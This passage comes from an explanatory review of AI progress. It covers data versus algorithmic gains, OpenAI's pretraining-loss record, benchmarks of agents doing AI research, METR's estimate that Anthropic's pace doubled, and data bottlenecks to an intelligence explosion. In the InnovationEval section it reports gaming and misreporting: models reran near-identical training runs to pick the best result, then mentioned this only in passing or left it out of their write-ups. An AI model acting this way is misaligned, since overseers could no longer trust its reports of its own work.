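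A multiplier also doesn't show what caused an efficiency gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain per year would make the later methods about a million times as efficient. The reviewer finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone account for this, since the two designs are not very different. One explanation in the review is better data, and the other is that a few algorithmic changes increase efficiency more as training runs get bigger.

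### Old recipes on new text

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the contribution of data by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a published model recipe, which includes choices such as the architecture and learning rate. They trained small models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because the models had learned from different collections and comparing how well they predicted text would have been unfair.

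| | Starting point, 2019 | By 2025 | Multiplier | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | OpenWebText: pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted | Collections such as UltraFineWeb: scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a trained model | 12.0 | 1.5 |
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo-2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

The effects of text and recipe were mostly independent, so their multipliers combine to about 44 over six years. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.

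This is good evidence that the choice of text matters a great deal for small models. It is weaker evidence about a shortage of text, because the models probably never ran short. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on just under 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText already had about 9 billion tokens. If Patel and Han's models were anywhere near that ratio, the factor of 12 reflects better text rather than more of it.

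The result may not hold for large models either. GPT-3 used 30,000 times as much computing as the largest runs in the experiment. Patel and Han point out that every useless page harms a small model because it has little capacity, while a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering can hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times.

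They also think the figure of 3.7 undervalues work on models. Much of that work made bigger training runs possible by preventing numerical failures or fitting the calculation into memory, which doesn't help a small run that would have worked anyway.

The choice of benchmarks may favour the newer text too. Developers of recent collections train filters to predict which pages will improve a model's performance. If they judge performance by multiple-choice questions, as is common, some of the gain comes from choosing text that suits this kind of test.

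### Data that people and models made for training

The experiment covers only curated web text, not synthetic data, expert-written tasks or reinforcement learning, which have become much more important since 2023. Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that data in this wider sense explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend a lot on this data, as the trade in training tasks shows.

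Distillation, which trains one model on the output of another, shows how large such gains can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the computing used to train the teacher, a multiplier of more than 30. But that figure excludes the computing used to train the teacher, and a leading laboratory's best model has no stronger teacher to learn from. Distillation is therefore a better explanation of how smaller models catch up than of how the best models improve.

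Millidge's argument is plausible. Unlike the scale explanation, it fits the review's observation that models improved over the preceding year even though developers hardly increased the computing used to train them. But spending doesn't measure results, and nobody outside the laboratories has run Patel and Han's comparison with synthetic and expert data.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the scale explanation, starting from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed modern components from small models, all the changes together increased the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the gains from each change would have given 21.7, so improvements to a model can overlap even if the gains from text and recipe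 mostly don't.

They then compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It was about 8-fold at a low standard of prediction and 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to a large training run of 2023 gives the following multipliers, according to the paper's revised version:

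| Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Training smaller models on more text for the same computing | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using more computing power on the transformer, a design invented in 2017. A laboratory could appear to make algorithmic progress every year without any new ideas. In one of the paper's examples, the same series of models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

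The total is an extrapolation to a run more than 100,000 times as large as the LSTM runs, which Epoch AI notes used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. At that distance, a small error in the slope would change the total greatly.

The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues list data selection as only one of several possible causes, along with errors in the slope, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations they didn't count. They ran no experiments on data. In an earlier comparison they cite, most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other, although the makers of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain.

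The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' table, the switch to transformers. The studies also measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues compare how well models predict held-out text, which captures little of the benefit of data chosen to teach exam skills.

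The row for training smaller models on more text also shows that data and algorithms are hard to separate. Researchers count this as an algorithmic improvement because it came from a better formula for dividing computing between model size and the amount of text. But developers need the extra text to use the formula, so a shortage of text would reduce this gain too.

### Did training on text stall?

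Until late 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence of whether the first stage of training was still improving at the leading laboratories. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record of this stage in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most other techniques only make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

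His measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. A model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% scores (0.22 + 1.61) / 2 = 0.92, the same as one that gives both 40%. Lower is better. The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts them into that kind of typical probability:

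| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models tested on the same held-out data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

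If OpenAI had run out of useful training data, its loss should have levelled off, so the record counts against the claim that a data shortage has already stopped progress in this stage of training. It does not show that there is enough human text, because the loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, and code is unusually easy to produce in quantity. Raschka suggests that some gains in this stage may come from working out how much code to include in the training mix. A larger share of code would lower this loss even if the model got no better at predicting legal briefs or medical notes.

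The record doesn't give the compute used for each model either, so nobody can calculate a compute multiplier from it. To explain the sudden change, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and compute at once. If so, the change in pace isn't evidence of a text shortage during the slow years or of AI systems speeding up research during the fast months. The explanation fits the dates, but gw doesn't claim to know that it is true.

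The measurement may also be misleading. OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, though the blog's author doubts it.

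Much of the progress that users notice also doesn't show up in loss. Loss was nearly the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 also had roughly equal losses, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. In 2026, by contrast, loss fell sharply, but two capability indexes showed no matching break in their trends. METR's researchers hypothesize that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

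So even a severe shortage of web text would limit only part of what has recently made models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar record for Anthropic's models, whose loss has also fallen over time. Kaplan stresses that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning.

### Choosing data by experiment

Patel and Han themselves raise the concern that the stock of data is finite. Nobody is producing a second internet, they write, and curation can improve a fixed collection only so much. If synthetic data can't extend that collection, they say, the main source of gains in this stage of training will run out, though they have no particular reason to expect this. Some forecasts of automated research include such a ceiling on data quality, which a later section ("Would a shortage of human data stop AI research from speeding itself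 up?") examines.

They report Greenblatt's reply that much of the past improvement in text collections came from work that automated researchers could do. A researcher proposes a new filter, trains one small model with it and one without it, and keeps the filter if the scores improve. A run of 10¹⁹ operations takes about seven hours on a single H100, a common AI chip, at 40% of its peak speed. Each test takes two runs, so a laboratory with 10,000 such chips could complete about 17,000 tests a day, far more than its staff could design and interpret. Automation could therefore speed up progress considerably even if most past progress came from data.

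This answers the objection that data work depends on slow human judgement. Epoch AI makes the related point that progress from better data may need less additional computing than progress from scale, so a large role for data could make rapid self-improvement easier. But small-scale tests can lead researchers to choose the wrong data, because large models tolerate text that harms small ones. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Automated researchers would still have to confirm their best filters in large training runs, and a laboratory can run only a few of those at a time.

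## How much AI research can AI systems do by themselves?

Testing text filters is routine AI research. Researchers also have to choose which ideas are worth testing, notice when a project is failing, and sometimes invent a new method. No one can write a worked example of a discovery before making it, so relying on human examples would limit models most in inventing methods. If models can only do the kinds of research that people have already shown them, recursive self-improvement (in which each improved AI system is better at producing the next improvement) will still require people.

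Agents working alone still score low on several tests of AI research. Yet Anthropic, which uses such agents heavily, appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### Improving on a working solution

RSI Bench, which Scale AI released on 2 December 2026, contains 45 research tasks contributed by about 60 AI researchers. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe tasks in ten areas, including choosing training data, designing model architectures and building better graders. The agent gets code, data, a solution that already works, and up to 12 hours of computing on an H100 chip. It can check its progress as often as it likes, but its score comes from a hidden test:

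score = 100 × (agent's result − baseline result) / (best possible result − baseline result)

In one task, the baseline solves 11% of a set of problems. An agent that solves 74% has gained 63 of a possible 89 points, so it has closed 71% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. An agent that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best of 13 models, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. Agents made real progress on infrastructure and post-training tasks, but no model closed more than 6.2% of the gap on average on tasks about pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They blame the agents' behaviour as much as their technical skill, because agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts.

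The low pretraining scores understate the agents' progress if they are measured against a loss of zero, which Yi and Gosai give as an example of an ideal result. No model can reach zero, because nobody can predict every word of a text with certainty. In OpenAI's own records, loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. That whole advance would close only 23% of the gap between GPT-3.5's loss and zero, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would close 8%. An agent that closes 6% of its gap in 12 hours may therefore have found something useful.

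The choice of tasks also lowers scores, because Scale's reviewers accept only tasks that leading models still do poorly on. Scale sells training data, so it benefits when a test shows that models have more to learn. But scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9% of the gap.

### Agents against human experts

RSI Bench compares agents with an ideal result, so its scores don't show how well a good researcher would do in the same 12 hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with people directly, measuring how well they design experiments and interpret the results. To separate this from programming skill, the model or person being tested only describes each experiment. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then runs it and writes a report.

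Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, with 40 hours of computing on one H100. The best attempt at each task became the standard, so a model's compute multiplier here compares it with an expert rather than with an older method.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, which means it would need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took an expert 40 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably faster than the experts, but how much faster is very uncertain. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

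The same model closed only 25 to 26% of the gap on RSI Bench. This is consistent with *TasteVal*, because human experts may also fall far short of the best possible result. A low score is therefore weak evidence that agents are worse than people at this kind of work.

Models are quickly getting better at reaching an expert's result with less compute, but they are improving more slowly at going beyond that result. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

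*TasteVal* also doesn't test whether models can pick interesting problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste. People picked the problems, designed the tasks to give quick, clear feedback, and spent an average of about 30 hours building each one. An automated laboratory would have to find problems and work out how to measure success on its own. When METR tested models, they did badly at working out how to measure success.

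### Adapting old methods, inventing new ones

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven models on 36 tasks, such as developing a model or making a program run faster on graphics chips. Each model made three attempts at each task, with 2 to 12 hours per attempt. Li and colleagues then used language models to judge whether each model's best solution to each task used a new method. Only three of the 252 solutions were judged to do so. The rest mainly adapted or combined established techniques.

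This is weaker evidence against AI systems than it seems, because the tasks rewarded better results whether or not the method was original. A human engineer with 12 hours to speed up a program would usually start with known techniques too. Li and colleagues also finished testing in July, before the models that now lead RSI Bench came out.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI models can invent a new method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They compared the results with SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO comes from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

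On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The figure falls to 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best. If a useless method's score has a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten runs will on average make the method look about 1.5 points better than it is. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A person therefore has to check such work before anyone relies on it. Training models on a judge's scores for their research reports could easily reinforce the same trick.

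The comparison with SDPO is harsh on the agents in one respect. Researchers rarely publish methods that fail, so Owen and Bye compared each agent with a human success. If one human project in 20 produces a method as good as SDPO, an equally capable agent would fail in 95% of attempts, and two failures would be likely.

That objection doesn't explain the results when models already had the answer. GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included the SDPO paper, and Astra searched the starting code for the method's name. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the paper's result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the paper's result when it was given the text of the paper. So agents also have trouble carrying out a long research project when someone else supplies the idea.

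AI systems can invent new methods in other fields, such as the construction in the Unique Games proof. But a proof checker can determine quickly and exactly whether a proof is correct, while a training experiment can take hours and gives a noisy result. An agent doing AI research therefore has fewer chances to learn which of its ideas work.

### Keeping to the first plan

An agent can waste most of its experiments by sticking with its first approach. For *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), researchers from Tsinghua University and other institutions had agents train other models. In 1,338 attempts, the agents completed 5,111 training runs and raised average benchmark scores from 10.4% to 23.0%, according to Turing Post, a newsletter. They prepared data, repaired failed runs and tuned settings without help. But they usually chose a training method at the start and kept it, trying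 a different strategy in only about 2% of cases.

The agents' first choice of training method often depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code mostly retrained all of a model's parameters by having it imitate examples, while Codex CLI preferred methods that adjust only a few parameters. A researcher who chose methods by habit like this would miss cases where the evidence favored a different method.

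The researchers then tried to supply what the agents lacked:

- **Experience.** They gave agents a journal of past experiments, a library of training recipes and known pitfalls taken from documentation, and a second agent to diagnose problems. Agents working alone had closed 48.6% of the gap to the version that the model's own developer had trained. With this help they closed 75.1%, but they still didn't change strategy when they needed to.
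- **Human guidance.** Advice led agents to a different first plan. Once training began, they went back to small adjustments.
- **More computing for the agent's own reasoning.** Two to eight times as much helped on easier tasks but made almost no difference on the hardest ones.

Written human knowledge therefore helped the agents carry out a plan, but not recognize when to abandon it. The experiment may exaggerate this problem, because the agents completed fewer than four training runs per attempt on average and so had little chance to start again. Agents might learn when to abandon a plan through reinforcement learning, but each practice attempt would include several training runs, so a developer could run far fewer attempts than in ordinary programming.

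### The pace inside Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 until then:

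| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the 80% is a share of the extra progress, AI added about 0.7 times the earlier pace, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

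Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

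Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of the assessment. He describes it as commissioned by Anthropic and points out that the company was about to sell shares to the public. METR says it took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and depends on companies for access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

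Self-interest could have led Anthropic to either overstate or understate its progress. A company selling shares has a reason to exaggerate, but Anthropic's earlier public statement understated its progress. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version of that document called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a low number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

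### Faster research with people still in charge

AI agents can make research much faster even if none can complete a project alone. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 60 for writing code, running small experiments and analysing results, and 40 for choosing ideas, waiting for large training runs and deciding what the results mean. If agents do the first part five times as fast, it takes 12 days, and the whole project takes 52. That is about 1.9 times as fast, with people still making every important decision.

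Even if agents did their part instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so the laboratory could work at most 2.5 times as fast. A larger speedup would require agents to take over some of the remaining work, which they did poorly in the tests of new methods and changes of plan.

METR also reports that AI working alone can't yet make major advances in the parts of model training that matter most, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. The poor result on InnovationEval is compatible with the doubling METR found, because InnovationEval tested whether an agent could complete a project without people, while METR measured what a company achieved with people, agents and a lot of computing power together.

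The doubling also applies to benchmark scores on well-specified tasks. Graders already exist for these tasks, so a developer can train for them and see at once whether a change helped. It is much less clear how much faster progress has become on work without such graders.

### Who decides that Claude led the work?

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the scale used, which Epoch AI devised. It runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI works entirely on its own). Work counts as led by AI at level 4, where the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person supervises. Over 90% of the work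 was at least collaborative, and none reached level 5.

For example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out whether a new filter improves a small model. If Claude writes the code, trains the models and reports the result, it has led the work. But the researcher chose the question and decided whether the answer was good enough to act on. In training terms, the researcher supplied both parts of the task, the instruction and the grader.

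Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from internal work records, messages and other documents dated July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The second model isn't a fully independent check, because models from the same family may make the same mistakes. If both tend to overrate what an agent contributed, as happened in the InnovationEval write-ups, using more tasks won't correct the error. Staff could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's verdicts to measure any such bias.

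Staff ratings also have problems. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's survey of employees for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Work records avoid some of these problems.

A small improvement can move many tasks from just below level 4 to just above it, so the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months doesn't mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold. The share of tasks also doesn't account for how important each task is, and people may still make the most important decisions.

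### Does the faster pace depend on human data?

Neither figure shows that Anthropic needed less human-made training data. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) argues that a crude form of self-improvement already exists and that it relies partly on expert-designed environments, which laboratories buy by the thousand. Agents can speed up each step of making these environments, starting with interviewing the human expert. On this account, AI speeds up research partly by helping experts produce more training material per hour. Progress could then double while laboratories still depended on experts just as much.

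*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is some evidence against an imminent shortage of human data, because METR saw internal material that outsiders can't. But the details of bottlenecks are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how much human-made data Anthropic expects to need.

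## Would a shortage of human data stop AI research from speeding itself up?

Anthropic's faster pace came from people and AI systems working together. Salvaggio recounts that in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that if machines could do such work better than people, each machine could design a better one, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". In the software-only version of this idea, AI systems find better training methods and use them on the laboratory's existing chips to produce AI systems that are better at research. Progress accelerates if each improvement takes less time than the one before.

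In a September 2026 Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson concludes that a lack of training data would slow an intelligence explosion, especially early on, but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

### Reaching the starting point

Davidson defines the start of an explosion as the point when a company's AI systems would make about as much research progress without people as its researchers would without modern AI. He guesses that people and AI together would then do perhaps ten times as much intellectual work as people alone. Experiments also need computing power, so he assumes software progress rises only with about the square root of this work. Software would then improve roughly three times as fast, and AI as a whole about twice as fast.

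METR has already estimated that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, but it also reports that AI working alone can't make major advances in the most important parts of model training. A doubled pace is therefore weak evidence that a company has reached Davidson's starting point.

Davidson concedes that a data shortage could significantly delay that start. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but far fewer records of good research judgement, such as deciding which experiment to run next. If reinforcement learning generalises poorly, laboratories may need training data for most parts of the research process. They could record researchers' screens, or build enough environments to cover the full range of research tasks. In Yi and Gosai's tests, agents did poorly on pretraining tasks, which suggests that some parts of the process still need this kind of data collection or environment building.

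This is a large concession, because someone who expects little transfer between tasks can accept the rest of Davidson's argument and still expect no explosion for many years.

Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much once an explosion is under way. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate efficiency gains, which let a laboratory reach the same ability with less computing and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. With a fixed number of chips, a laboratory couldn't train its models on vastly more data even if that data were available. Davidson does expect problems with the data's coverage and quality.

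### Techniques that nobody has written about

Current models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and code repositories. If AI systems invent a replacement, none of that material will exist for it. The same goes for any new programming language or way of organising research. AI systems that match human researchers on existing methods could therefore fall behind them on new methods that AI invents. Davidson calls this loss of ability a "paradigm tax".

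The tax arises because models have poor sample efficiency. Davidson estimates that they train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. A researcher can often pick up a new technique from a paper and some practice, but a model may need thousands of varied examples.

AI systems could write up their inventions as training data for the next model. Davidson thinks this would help less than it seems, because a handful of papers can't replace millions of documents that use an idea in different contexts. A lab would have to generate a similarly large and varied collection, and models often learn less from purely synthetic data than from a mix that includes human writing.

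In InnovationEval, Claude Fable 5 couldn't match the SDPO paper's result even when given the paper's text. That failure fits this argument, but it was one model on one project, and human researchers often fail to reproduce papers too.

The experiments with esoteric programming languages suggest an easier way to pass on an invention. Written advice alone made almost no difference to the three weaker agents, but a small library of helper functions let two of them solve most of the Brainfuck problems. An AI system that invents a training method could likewise pass on working software along with a description. Later models could then use the method without fully understanding it. They might need a deeper understanding to improve on it, and that usually takes longer to develop. As Davidson points out, physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

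Teaching a model one new technique after another may erode its older general abilities. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, told Dwarkesh Patel that this begins after hundreds of small updates. 张 writes in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary of the discussion, that reinforcement learning does less damage but also adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said this is why developers eventually train a new base model. If so, a laboratory might have to repeat much of its most expensive training to teach its models a major new technique, unless they could learn it by reading about it while they work.

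A laboratory can skip a technique that isn't worth the tax, but giving up promising methods also slows progress. Davidson expects the tax to disappear eventually. No person can have ten years' experience with a brand-new method, whereas thousands of copies of an AI system could read everything about it and practise in parallel.

That outcome requires much better sample efficiency, which will probably take new paradigms, as Transformer reports. So removing the tax will probably require the sort of invention that the tax makes hard to master. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the related objection that researchers must learn from little data, because their judgement has to keep up with a changing field. An accelerating explosion might therefore be impossible until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people.

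Davidson is optimistic because people already learn this efficiently, which shows that it is possible. That doesn't mean a laboratory can find the method quickly, and Davidson says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved. On the other hand, AI companies can watch their own systems do research, see where they fail, and have human experts make data for those weaknesses while experts can still help. Few other industries give AI companies such direct access to the work they want to automate.

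### Data better than the best experts can make

The second difficulty is improving data quality. Laboratories have done this partly by removing bad text and partly by hiring better people to make new material. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that people could readily provide, or that developers could readily derive from things people have built. To go beyond that ceiling, a laboratory has to construct better examples, because nobody has produced any for it to collect.

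One method is to let a model think for longer. If a model designs a good experiment only after ten hours of reasoning, the laboratory can train the next model to produce an equally good design in one hour, then give that model ten hours to produce a better one. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by learning to match the results of its own search. But the extra reasoning uses chips that could otherwise run experiments.

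Another method is to set tasks that nobody can do but that someone or something can check. Human experts already write some tasks like this. For example, an expert might specify a program she couldn't write herself and supply tests that would show whether it works. A successful attempt would be better than any demonstration she could have given.

Both methods depend on recognising better work, which is easy when a proof checker or a test suite can check it. It is much harder to tell whether a research plan is better than the best plan a person would have written, unless someone carries out both.

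### Does the cost stay the same at every step?

Davidson argues that progress would still accelerate. Above the ceiling, a laboratory has no better human data for one improvement or for the next, so both become harder by about the same factor. If the second would have been faster than the first, it still would be. In his example, an intelligence explosion that would have taken four months to reach somewhat superhuman AI, and one more to reach superintelligence, instead takes six months and then one and a half. He would be surprised if the two effects together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

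An invented example shows how much depends on the factor staying the same. Suppose the first step takes 12 months without any data shortage, and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The steps shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them adds up to 40 months. The other rows add the cost of missing human data:

| Extra cost | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All steps |
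|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 40 months |
| 1.5-fold at every step | 18 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 60 months |
| 1.5-fold at first, growing 1.2-fold per step | 18 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 112.5 months |
| 1.5-fold at first, growing 1.5-fold per step | 18 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 20.8 | No limit |

If the cost is constant, Davidson is right that progress accelerates and that the explosion takes less than twice as long. If the cost grows 1.5-fold per step, each step takes 1.05 times as long as the last (0.7 × 1.5), so progress slows down. Progress accelerates only if the cost grows less than about 1.43-fold per step. In the third row the cost grows more slowly than that, so progress still accelerates, but the explosion takes almost three times as long. Davidson's claim about acceleration can therefore hold if the cost grows moderately, but his claim about the delay requires a nearly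 constant cost.

Davidson's argument shows that every step above the ceiling lacks human data, but not that the substitute will take no more resources at each step. He considers the possibility that the resources needed rise gradually as data approaches the ceiling. In that case, past trends already include the slowdown, and progress beyond the ceiling could accelerate more than those trends imply. He thinks an abrupt rise is more likely. But the resources needed might also keep rising beyond the ceiling, if better work becomes steadily harder to recognise.

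Small self-play experiments suggest that the harm from a shortage of human data depends on the grader. R-Zero's majority-vote labels became less accurate as its questions got harder, while a proof checker doesn't lose accuracy this way. AI research lies between these cases because experiments provide an outside check, but a noisy one. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many runs, so checking will take more runs if the remaining improvements are small.

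The overall pace of progress somewhat supports Davidson's view. He points out that training data in many areas is already close to the human-quality ceiling, so if software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. However, AI assistance may have hidden a rising data cost, and experts supplied data throughout. The estimate also reflects well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to grade.

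Spending on data is harder to interpret. Nathan Lambert wrote in an earlier Interconnects post that each new task was becoming more expensive to solve, which would contradict a constant cost, but he gave no figures. invertedpassion puts the data-generation industry at $10 billion and thinks it could reach $100 billion in a few years. Labs might be spending more because each improvement needs more data, or because better models make each purchase more valuable. Davidson also warns that suppliers' revenue overstates how much expert work they supply, since it includes profit margins, unskilled labour and sales to other customers.

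The need for human data could therefore plausibly stay constant for research problems where results can be checked with software or cheap experiments, but there is little evidence that it would where progress depends on judgement.

### Research feedback against diminishing returns

The invented example assumes that each step takes 0.7 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates before any data requirement applies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether that kind of assumption is reasonable. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up research. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work.

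The report illustrates this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come even faster.

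The key number is *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. The next doubling then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, with twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long:

| *r* | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 |
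| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.03 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| 2.06 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 |

Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. A constant data cost slows every doubling but leaves *r* unchanged. A growing cost has the same effect as a lower *r*, so it can end the acceleration.

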